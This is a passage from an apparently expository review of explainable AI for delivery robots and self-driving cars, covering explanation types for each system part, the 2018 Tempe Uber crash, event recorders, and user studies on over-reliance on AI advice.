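| Chat with buttons | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Adapted chat | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

Every interface with explanations made people more likely to give up a correct answer. The GPT-4 chat was significantly worse than the dashboard in this respect, and its users abandoned a correct answer about nine times in ten when the AI disagreed. The two chats with buttons did not differ significantly from the dashboard. Compared with no explanations, only the button chat made people significantly more willing to accept correct advice. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. All five groups would have done better by accepting the AI's answer every time.

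The trial provides little evidence that conversation improved understanding. The abstract reports that it did, but how well people felt they understood did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the button chats. He and colleagues also measured understanding objectively by comparing the three features people considered most important with the SHAP ranking. On this measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the groups with the other three interfaces. SHAP is an imperfect standard, but all four interfaces offered its scores, so people who had absorbed them should have done well.

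He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something better than they do. Participants who rated their understanding and trust more highly also tended to over-rely on the AI. If the illusion did occur, it may also partly explain the ratings in the MIRIAM study and users' satisfaction with any chat interface.

There are reasons to be careful with the GPT-4 result, since the researchers added that group after preregistering the study and GPT-4 is now an old model. A newer model would probably describe the explanations more accurately. But people in this trial went wrong by accepting bad advice, and a more fluent explainer could easily make that mistake more common.

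These results are more compatible with TalkToModel's than they seem. People find a specific fact faster and more reliably by asking for it, and an engineer with a list of things to check should have that option. But knowing the facts behind a prediction doesn't tell people whether it is right. Participants in the loan trial had to judge that for themselves, and the explanations mostly served as arguments for the AI's advice. The adapted chat was meant to counter this by directing people back to their own reasons, but it made no significant difference. Having everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice wasn't enough either.

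A passer-by has little to lose if a chat makes her trust the delivery robot slightly too much, but a remote supervisor who has to approve or stop a detour is in the same position as the participants in the loan trial. If the supervisor asks why the robot considers the crossing blocked, a fluent explanation citing shape, distance and movement could persuade her that a cardboard cut-out is a person. He and colleagues suggest that the conversation should reveal a system's weaknesses as well as its reasons. The chat might show the supervisor the camera image with every answer and warn her, without being asked, that a cut-out can also score above 0.80. A trial like theirs could test whether such warnings would make her more willing to overrule the robot.

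## Which explanation suits which part of the system

To understand the delivery robot's whole detour, an engineer needs explanations of five programs, and no single type of explanation works for all of them. The table pairs each program with the type that seems to fit it best. Conversational explanation has no row because it is useful for every program, letting people move from one explanation to the next.

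| Part | What it decides | What people ask | Type that fits | What that type leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is there: "person on crossing", 0.90 | Why did it take that for a person? | Feature attribution, checked by altering the image | Whether anyone was really there, and what later parts did with the score |
| Prediction | What will happen: a 45-second wait | Why did it expect such a long wait? | Counterfactual: what change in the scene would have shortened the wait | Whether the forecast was any good, and whether its inputs were right |
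| Planning | What to do: take the footbridge | Why didn't it just wait? | Contrastive, drawn from a rule trace where there are rules | Where the 45 seconds came from, and why the limit is 30 |
| Control | How to move: wheel speeds for the ramp | Why did it slow down there? | Trace of the equations, with commanded and measured speeds | Why the robot was on that path |
| Supervisor | Whether the path may go ahead | Why did it step in, or fail to? | Rule trace that includes the checks the path passed | Dangers for which nobody wrote a limit, and errors in the data it received |

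Kuznietsov and colleagues searched for publications up to September 2023 and found many on explaining perception and planning in cars but very few on control. Developers have since moved more of the planning and some of the supervision to learned models, which makes the lower rows of the table harder to fill than they look.

### Perception and prediction

Attribution suits perception because people's questions about perception are about the image. By 2023, researchers had mostly drawn heatmaps for cameras and neglected lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, although most leading perception systems use it. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe one exception, in which researchers systematically removed laser points from a scene and recorded how the network's detections changed. The same test on the delivery robot could show whether its laser readings contributed to the 0.90. If they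 didn't, the robot might mistake a flat cardboard cut-out for a person.

A monitor for traffic-sign recognition partly avoids the difficulty of checking whether a heatmap is right. It stores a typical heatmap for each kind of sign and compares the current one with it while the car drives. For this to work, the two only have to differ when the network is wrong, and engineers can measure how often they do without interpreting either heatmap.

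Counterfactuals work better for prediction than for perception because the inputs are positions and speeds, which people can read, instead of pixels. The engineer might double the pedestrian's walking speed and find that the predicted wait drops from 45 to 25 seconds. She would also know that the robot would have waited, since 25 is below the limit in rule 2. Many methods in the review instead display attention weights, the numbers by which a network weights its inputs. These can look sensible without reflecting how the network reached its prediction, whereas anyone with access to the system can check a counterfactual by running it.

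Some prediction software is interpretable by design because it works out which goal would make another road user's movements sensible. An explanation can then name that goal, such as turning left. This only works if the designers anticipated the goal, which is a serious limitation for people who cross roads in unexpected places.

### Planning, control and supervision

People see what a robot does and usually expected something else, so contrastive explanations suit planning. If the planner has no rules to trace, the answer has to come from simulation or from a change to the planner itself. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, changed the planner. It was a neural network trained on 80 hours of human driving, which generated candidate paths and scored each by how human-like it was. They replaced the final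 scoring layer with two steps:

1. A classifier rates each path and its surroundings for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle".
2. A new layer calculates the score from these ratings alone.

The choice between candidate paths depends on the ratings, much as rule 2 depends on whether the crossing is blocked. Driving performance in simulation changed by less than 1%.

In a test of a real car at a closed site, the ratings helped correct a mistaken explanation. The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone. But the rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place.

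The concept names can be misleading. On test data, the classifier's precision was only 23%, so most of the concepts it assigned did not match the scene's label. The number behind "approaching stopped vehicle" did affect the choice of path, but a driver could be wrong to assume that it always measures what its name suggests. The ratings also don't explain why the network detected a stopped vehicle beside a cone, which is a question for attribution.

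Control is easier to explain when the software consists of equations, because an engineer can put the recorded numbers into them and recalculate the wheel speeds. She should also compare the commanded speed with the measured one. If the robot crawls up the ramp when it was commanded to move at walking pace, the motors or a slippery surface are more likely causes than the software. Learned controllers need more than these checks. Kuznietsov and colleagues found only one controller that was readable by design and one surrogate for a controller in their review. In the readable design, a network proposes a command, and a final step that people can follow moves it into a set of safe commands. Logging the command before and after that step would show when the correction had determined the movement.

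The supervisor's interventions need their own explanation, because people may otherwise credit them to the planner. When Kenny and colleagues tested their car with a cyclist, it stopped safely every time, but the rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. Perception had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. Separate rule-based systems overrode it. The safety driver noticed the low rating and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds, which was the right response because the planner had failed every test.

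When a supervisor blocks a path, people often see nothing happen. Herbold and colleagues have a separate template for this case, which names the expected action and the unmet condition. A good trace would also list the checks that a path passed, because after an accident people ask why the supervisor allowed the path. If the supervisor is a learned model, as Waymo's is, the trace may end at an opaque score, just as the planner's trace ends at the 0.90.

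### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The preliminary findings cited earlier suggested that the software had recognised the danger but could not brake. The final report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a longer series of failures. The table follows the report's timeline.

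| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
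| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |

The prediction kept returning to "stationary" because the software discarded the earlier positions of an object whenever the object's classification changed. It then had only the usual goal of that type of object to predict a path from, so it could not calculate that she was moving across the road. Unknown objects had no usual goal, so it treated them as stationary. Even when the classification stayed the same, the software predicted that she would pass beside the car, because vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally follow the lane.

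Uber also limited automatic braking. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² per second. If a situation needed harder or faster braking, the software treated it as an emergency and held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision, not just make it less severe.

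Each type of explanation could have revealed a different part of what went wrong. Feature attribution might have shown why the classification kept changing, perhaps because the outline of a woman behind a bicycle resembled several things in turn. That would have helped Uber improve the classifier. But it would not have revealed that each change erased the record of her earlier positions, because that happened in a different part of the software.

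A rule trace of the prediction would have shown this. The trace for 2.6 seconds before impact would have had four entries: the object is now a bicycle, its classification is new, so it has no earlier positions, and so it is stationary. An engineer reading these entries would probably have wondered how an object that had been there for three seconds could have no earlier positions.

The contrastive explanation for why the car carried on rather than braked depends on the moment. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it carried on because the software predicted that the "vehicle" would stay in the next lane. According to the NTSB, the car was then about 74 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from Uber's limits gives about 26 metres for the braking to build up and another 16 to stop, so the car had room to stop without emergency braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it no longer had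 room to stop, and the one-second delay kept it from even starting to brake.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a counterfactual test of the whole system, in which Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. This version kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it no longer suppressed braking. Uber reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before. But it also included other changes, so the test can't show how much difference the lost positions alone made. To find that out, somebody would have to change only the rule that discarded them and run the data again.

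A conversational explanation would not have helped the operator in the car, because the software gave her no alert when it began to suppress braking and alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. Investigators did question Uber step by step after the crash, requesting a playback of the sensor data and later asking what effect the company's changes would have had.

The software's main fault was in how its parts were joined. Perception erred in never classifying the woman as a pedestrian, but a car also has to avoid a bicycle crossing its path. The error became dangerous because a change of classification in one part deleted information that another part needed. Similarly, the delay before braking relied on the operator to act, but no part of the software alerted her that the delay had started. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have been a further safeguard, but it switched off whenever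 Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands.

This judgement concerns only the software. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash as a whole was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. No explanation of the software could have revealed where the operator was looking, which investigators learned from a camera inside the car.

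### Combining the explanations of the parts

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) report in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that most research on explainable AI deals with a single network, and only a handful of publications explain a whole system with interacting parts. They propose placing an explainer between the user and the parts of the vehicle. It would take the user's question, collect information from the parts involved, and return one answer.

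Such an explainer doesn't have to run on the robot. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines explainable systems in a way that allows a separate system to give the explanation, at a different time and place. In the paper's example, a smart-home app tells a man why the coffee machine ignored his order earlier. An operator's server could similarly explain yesterday's detour.

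Leue and colleagues also want to define an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps somebody understand. This is much stricter than the ISO/IEC definition and would exclude the operator's story about keeping the crossing free. But they require developers to derive explanations from provably correct models of the system. Nobody has such a model of the network behind the 0.90, so their definition, taken literally, would exclude every attribution of that score. It would be more practical to use the definition to mark which parts of a combined explanation come from the log and which are estimates.

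Collecting the parts' explanations is not enough if they contradict each other. Gilpin (2020), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, describes an architecture called Anomaly Detection through Explanations, which is meant to find and resolve such contradictions. It works in three steps:

1. A monitor around each part judges whether its output is reasonable and gives reasons, in a symbolic language that all the monitors share.
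2. A central program, the explanation synthesizer, compares these reasons and looks for inconsistencies between parts.
3. It decides which parts to trust and builds an argument tree, which people can search for the reasons behind the conclusion.

In Tempe, a synthesizer could have compared the claim "the object is stationary" with the positions the sensors had recorded over the previous three seconds, which contradicted it. But somebody would have had to keep those positions and write a rule that stationary objects don't move. Gilpin reports only preliminary results on simulated vehicle scenarios.

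Kuznietsov and colleagues propose SafeX, a framework that combines methods from their review. Its central component, the explainable monitoring system, answers users' questions with information from all the parts and checks each part's output for safety. They sketch one version for opaque networks and another for parts that are readable by design.

| Part | If it is an opaque network | If it is readable by design |
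|---|---|---|
| Perception | Heatmaps, a surrogate that relates detection errors to conditions in the surroundings, and a monitor that double-checks pedestrians | A network that has to identify named concepts first |
| Planning | A map of likely goals, simulations that look for the causes of a decision, and a decision tree that checks the plan | A search through named manoeuvres, which people can retrace |
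| Control | A surrogate that groups similar control signals | A network with a readable correction to safe commands |

SafeX is only a concept. Researchers have tested the methods in the table individually but not as a combined system, and every monitor takes computing time from a vehicle that has to react quickly. Attaching a monitor to each part could repeat the mistake in Tempe, where a monitor that received the same wrong prediction would have classified a plan to steer around a stationary object as safe. Kuznietsov and colleagues also recommend that the layers of monitoring check one another, which is probably the most important part of the proposal because it could catch errors that arise between the parts.

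### Event recorders

After an accident, all these methods depend on what the system recorded. Omeiza and colleagues describe the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl crossing a road alone and nobody sees it. The vehicle's stored data is then the only evidence of what it detected and decided.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) credits Winfield and Jirotka with proposing an "ethical black box" for robots, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. In a robot that reasons about ethical rules, it would also record the steps of that reasoning. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the box should store sensor readings, motor commands, internal status and the AI's high-level decisions, all with dates and times, and be secure and rugged enough to survive an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022)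 presents a draft open standard for it.

Each type of explanation needs different records from the delivery robot:

- Attribution needs the camera image and the exact version of the perception network. With only the 0.90, nobody can calculate the Shapley values afterwards.
- A rule trace needs the score, the predicted wait, both thresholds and the version of the rules, with times.
- A contrastive explanation from a planner also needs the map, the destination and the forecasts, so that the planner can run again with the alternative that the person expected.
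- An explanation of the supervisor needs a record of every path it checked, including the ones it allowed.

Storing camera images raises privacy problems because the images show passers-by. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* left open which data to record, how often and for how long. Recorders normally overwrite their oldest entries. Those in aircraft keep 17 to 25 hours, but some in cars keep only 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would have covered the final approach in Tempe. In Tallinn, according to Starship, the robot stood beside the road for several minutes after the crash, so a 30-second recorder that kept running would have overwritten the crossing.

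It also matters who holds the record. Uber supplied the data for the Tempe timeline, and Starship supplied the telemetry for its own defence. Even with the Tempe data, the NTSB notes, a communication delay made it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

Investigators can fill some gaps in the recorded data by interviewing people. For example, a witness in Tallinn could confirm that the traffic light was red even if the robot had recorded it as green. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which a volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers investigated it by combining data from the black box with interviews of the wearer and witnesses.

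### End-to-end driving networks

An end-to-end network has no separate parts to examine, so most of the table doesn't apply to it. Counterfactuals still work, because they require only the network's input and output. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe a method that generates new versions of a street scene with slightly changed objects and checks whether the network's decision changes. An investigator could use it to test which of Starship's suggested causes mattered, by removing the lit billboard from the Tallinn image and then brightening the scene. The result would cover only the changes she tried, and an unrealistic image could mislead her.

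Heatmaps are also an option, with the weaknesses described earlier. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a version by Kim and Canny that first marks the regions a network attends to and then filters out those that don't affect the steering. The filtering at least tests whether the highlighted regions influence what the network does.

Some networks, including Waymo's 2025 design, produce readable intermediate results, such as a map of the surrounding objects. The engineer should find out whether the network calculates the path from these results or only produces them alongside it. In one design in the review, the planner uses the readable forecast of where other road users will be to compare paths, so a wrong forecast can change the path. If the results are only a by-product, they may be correct while the car acts on something else.

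Other networks generate explanations of their own driving. An early system used BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with written descriptions and explanations. One network controlled the car, and a second learned to produce sentences like those in the collection. The researchers aligned the two networks' attention, which makes it likelier that both use the same parts of the image but doesn't guarantee that the car stopped for the stated reason. A later dataset, BDD-OIA, reduced the task to four actions and 21 standard explanations. Learning to predict the explanations as well as the actions made one network's choice of action more accurate. This suggests that the explanations contain useful information, but a network can still predict the right action and a fitting explanation through partly separate calculations. Discussing a related system, Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that decisions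 and explanations do not necessarily correlate.

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) considers cases where a car's driving, its comment on that driving, or both are wrong. If a car drives through a red light and its comment is that it should have stopped, engineers learn that something is wrong with its perception. If its comment is that the light was green, they may not notice the error. The paper calls the second case the worst.

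But the second comment might be more faithful. If the network had classified the light as green, that was its reason for driving on, and a comment that mentions the red light must have come from another calculation. The paper judges comments by whether they are true of the street, which is what a passenger needs to know, but an engineer also needs to know whether they are true of the network. A better comment would separate the two by stating that the network classified the light as green and showing the camera image beside it.

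Networks like the one Kenny and colleagues built offer a stronger link between explanation and decision, because the decision has to pass through the named concepts. Kenny and colleagues expect their method to work with any trained network, but so far they have tested it on a planner that receives a list of objects from separate perception software, which is easier than starting from raw pixels.

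### Language-model agents

The 2023 review barely covers models that generate text. Kuznietsov and colleagues thought such models might one day explain their own decisions, but that nobody had yet verified this. Given the results of the hint tests described earlier, a model's written reasoning seems useful for suggesting explanations that the engineer can test, but not as a replacement for the table.

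How much of the table still applies depends on how developers build the agent. If the model calls separate tools to detect objects and predict the wait, the engineer can explain the 0.90 and the 45 seconds as before. Ordinary software still turns the wheels, and she can explain that with a trace. Only the planning row changes, because a language model now chooses between waiting and the footbridge. If the model instead receives the camera image directly and writes "take the footbridge", her options for explaining the choice are much the same as with an end-to-end network.

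For the planning row, she can get a contrastive answer by rerunning the decision with a shorter wait, as in the test described earlier. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so she has to run each version many times and compare the counts. If the model takes the footbridge in 19 of 20 runs with a 45-second wait and in 4 of 20 with a 20-second wait, the wait clearly affects the choice.

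The supervisor matters more for such an agent than for the rule-based robot, because nobody can read the planner's rules in advance. Developers would do well to keep the supervisor outside the model, with written limits and its own log. When the supervisor blocks a path, people can find out which limit the path broke, even if they can't tell why the model proposed it.

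## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Whether explanations help people depends on which outcome researchers measure. A remote supervisor may like a faithful explanation of a detour, learn from it, and still approve a detour she should have stopped.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | For the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of the explanation | She finds it clear and detailed enough |
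| Understanding | Questions about what the system did or will do | She predicts that the robot will wait if the expected wait is 20 seconds |
| Trust | Ratings of the system | She feels that the robot is reliable |
| Appropriate reliance | How often people accept right and wrong advice | She approves good detours and stops bad ones |
| Quality of the joint decision | The share of final decisions that are right | She and the robot together do better than either would alone |

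*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A rise in one can offset a fall in the other, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Suppose the robot proposes 100 detours, of which 80 are good. Without explanations, the supervisor approves 70 of the good ones and stops 12 of the bad ones, so she is right 82 times. With explanations, she approves 76 good ones but stops only 6 bad ones, and is again right 82 times. Her over-reliance has risen from 40% to 70%, so the explanations have done harm if bad detours are dangerous.

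### What people like and what they learn

An experiment on self-driving cars shows that explanations can affect satisfaction, understanding and trust differently. In *Towards Accountability*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues asked 101 people to imagine being passengers and showed them traffic scenarios as series of captioned pictures. The captions told one group why the car acted as it did ("why") and another why it didn't do something else ("why not"). A third group read what would follow from an action ("what if"), and a fourth read only what the car was doing ("what"). Everyone then took a quiz on new scenarios without captions.

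| Caption | Average quiz score, out of 30 | Average rating of the explanations, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |

The why-not group scored highest on the quiz, but the why group liked its explanations most, so a manufacturer that picked captions by customer satisfaction would have passed over the ones that people learned most from. Trust in self-driving cars mostly fell slightly, and people's quiz scores did not predict how their trust changed.

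Ten of the quiz questions were about accountability, meaning which road user had broken a rule. The why-not group did significantly better on these than each of the other groups. However, its captions for near misses and collisions also stated the traffic rule, for example that vehicles on a side road must give way, while the why captions only mentioned the offence. People who have read the rule can more easily tell who broke it. In the emergency scenarios, the two kinds of caption had much the same content, but the why-not group still did better, so the contrast probably helped too.

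An older experiment, reported in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (Lim, Dey and Avrahami, 2009), suggests the opposite. It showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour with different explanations, then tested their understanding. Explaining why the system behaved as it did led to better understanding and more trust, while explaining why it did not do something else led to lower understanding but adequate performance. Which type works better may depend on whether people already expect the system to do something else.

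Lower trust can also be the right result. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), a driving-simulator study, passengers felt less safe and more anxious as the car's perception made more errors. A passenger who may have to take over needs to know about those errors, even though a company might want to hide them to keep passengers calm.

### Explanations as arguments for the AI

Many experiments have found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked at eight such experiments and found that in all of them the AI alone was more accurate than the people, whether they worked alone or with its help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. When the AI is more accurate than the people, anything that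 makes them agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even if they don't understand its reasoning.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some groups saw only its recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or phrases, chosen by LIME or by an expert. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

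On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. When LIME's highlights were added, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

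The expert's highlights improved accuracy no more than LIME's, so better explanations did not solve the problem. For the logic questions, one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, so when the AI recommended a wrong answer, people read a competent argument for it. The operator's story about keeping the crossing free for pedestrians could mislead a supervisor in the same way.

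The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its recommended answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. People working alone would not have made most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

### Making people think first

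People might resist bad advice better if they had to form their own view before reading it. Buçinca and others tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements in terms of carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour.

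Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make a decision first, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers call these three obstacles cognitive forcing functions. The table gives the results for the 199 people in the analysis and combines the three obstacles because their results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice behind an obstacle |
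|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced over-reliance on the AI when people chose an ingredient, but did not improve overall performance. When the AI was wrong, people who faced an obstacle still did much worse than people who had no AI. Those who trusted the AI more, or would have liked to use it often, also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so user ratings would be a poor guide for choosing between these designs.

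A delivery company could hide the robot's conclusion until the supervisor has looked at the camera image and recorded whether anyone is on the crossing. This would be easy to do, but a similar precaution was not enough in the loan trial described earlier.

### Making mistakes easy to see

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often choose to over-rely on AI to save effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, they may reasonably skip the check and accept the advice. The researchers tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the recommendation was wrong.

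- In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. In the large ones, which had 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy.
- When the explanation gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path and about the same as with no explanation.
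- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice. Only 15 people saw this version.
- A bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer, instead of one cent, also reduced over-reliance.

The last experiment measured how much money the explanations were worth to people. The explanations were worth more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

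These results fit those of Bansal and colleagues, since reading an argument about a logic question takes nearly as much thought as answering it. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path that never crosses a wall proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it. People can therefore use the explanation without knowing whether it is faithful. Few explanations prove anything about the answer. The attribution scores for shape, distance and movement, for example, do not let the supervisor tell a pedestrian from a cardboard cut-out.

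An enlarged image of whatever the network classified as a person would help her more, because she can check it at a glance. She can also check the rule trace quickly, but only the part that starts from the score and the predicted wait.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

People also use explanations to learn, so that they can later decide without the AI. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, wanted to help them by addressing the mistake they were about to make. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters with different goals, abilities and preferences. The software produced its explanations in four steps:

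1. A model of the task recommends an exercise, which is the fact.
2. A second model, trained on the choices of ordinary people, predicts which other exercise people would probably pick. This is the foil.
3. A program compares the two and keeps only the respects in which they differ.
4. The language model GPT-4 puts the differences into words and adds common knowledge, for example that running is better than pilates for losing weight because it is a cardio exercise.

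This method doesn't need the user to state a foil. A company could predict the foil from what new supervisors usually expect the delivery robot to do at a blocked crossing.

The 628 participants in the analysis first answered five questions alone. They then answered 14 with or without an AI, depending on their group, and five more alone. The table shows how well they did on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

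| What people saw during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| A recommendation with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| A contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| A contrast with their own choice, after they had made it | 43% |
| A contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with the predicted choice than from an ordinary explanation. The advantage over the random contrast was less certain, so part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options. People who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking gained the most. The final questions came right after the training, so it is unclear whether the improvement lasts.

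While people still had the AI's help, the contrast made no significant difference to their accuracy. Over-reliance was 58% with either the predicted contrast or the ordinary explanation. The design made a reduction unlikely, because whenever the AI recommended the wrong exercise, the foil was an even worse one, so people were comparing two wrong answers with an explanation of which was better.

How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. Those who had to choose first and then read why the AI's choice was better learned about as much as those who saw the predicted contrast before choosing, but they felt less competent and less free to decide. A company that wants its supervisors to improve should therefore occasionally test them without the software instead of asking whether the explanations are helpful.

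### Evidence for and against each option

Miller, whose survey brought contrastive explanation into AI research, has proposed a larger change, which he calls evaluative AI. The software would show evidence for and against each option and leave the decision to the person, rather than recommend one option and justify it.

The supervisor's options might be that the crossing is blocked or clear. The object's shape and its distance from the robot would count towards "blocked". If the object were a cut-out, the screen would also show that it hadn't moved for a minute and that the laser readings were flat. An explanation that gave only the reasons for the 0.90 could easily leave out both facts.

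There is little direct evidence on the proposal. Buçinca and colleagues describe one study of an interactive version, in which people revise their hypotheses and see which evidence supports or contradicts them. They report that it seems to avoid the problem that people dislike having a decision criticized after they have made it. This finding is about how people feel about the interface and doesn't show that they make better decisions.

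Bansal and colleagues tested something similar when they explained the AI's two most likely answers instead of one. Accuracy did not differ significantly. They also tried explaining the second answer only when the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped. Disagreeing with the AI helps only if people can find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

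Both experiments still gave people a recommendation, so they don't test Miller's main idea. A fair test would leave out the recommendation and include the right answer among the options. The extra reading could be a serious drawback for somebody who oversees many robots at once. It might make sense to show both sides only when a mistake would be dangerous or the network's score is close to the threshold, though a confident mistake would then get through.

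### People who can correct the system

The results look better when people use explanations to find faults in a model. Stumpf's lecture slides, *Explainable AI*, describe an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students a classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment had no comparison group, and all the students had studied machine learning, but few people would keep trusting the classifier after seeing the snow highlighted.

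Stumpf also describes a 2015 experiment by Kulesza and colleagues in which 77 people had half an hour to improve a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. One group used EluciDebug, a tool that explained the program's decisions and let people adjust the program. The other group could only correct labels.

| | With EluciDebug | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the program at the end | 85% | 77% |
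| Messages people worked on | 47 | 182 |
| Score on a test of understanding | 15.8 | 10.4 |

The first group also had better controls, so we can't attribute all of the benefit to the explanations. But combining the two is realistic, since an engineer who learns that the robot's network ignores stationary objects can retrain it. A supervisor approving a single detour can't retrain the network, and a passer-by has no control over the robot at all.

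### Comparing the four types

Only a few experiments have tested different types of explanation on the same task. In 2009, Stumpf and colleagues compared rules, similar examples, and keywords, which are a simple form of feature attribution. People understood the rules best. They also did well with keywords, but had trouble with negative weights, which concern absent words. The similar examples caused serious problems. Despite these differences in understanding, people had no clear overall preference.

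The widest comparison is *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of 286 people. It covered feature importance, decision trees, counterfactuals, explanations in ordinary language, similar cases, probability scores and no explanation at all. The results favoured counterfactuals and showed weaknesses in probability scores. Bansal and colleagues found that confidence scores did as well as explanations. These findings can both be true, because people can take a score of 62% as a reason to be careful without learning how the system works.

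In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), one group of people explained a self-driving car's actions and a second group rated the explanations. Explanations that stated a purpose, such as that the car changed lanes to pass a slow vehicle, got better ratings than counterfactual ones. These ratings may reflect how people explain one another's behaviour. They are a reason to mention the car's goal if its software has one, but an operator who invented a considerate motive would also get good ratings.

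| Comparison | Where researchers have made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution and rules | Stumpf and colleagues | People understood rules better |
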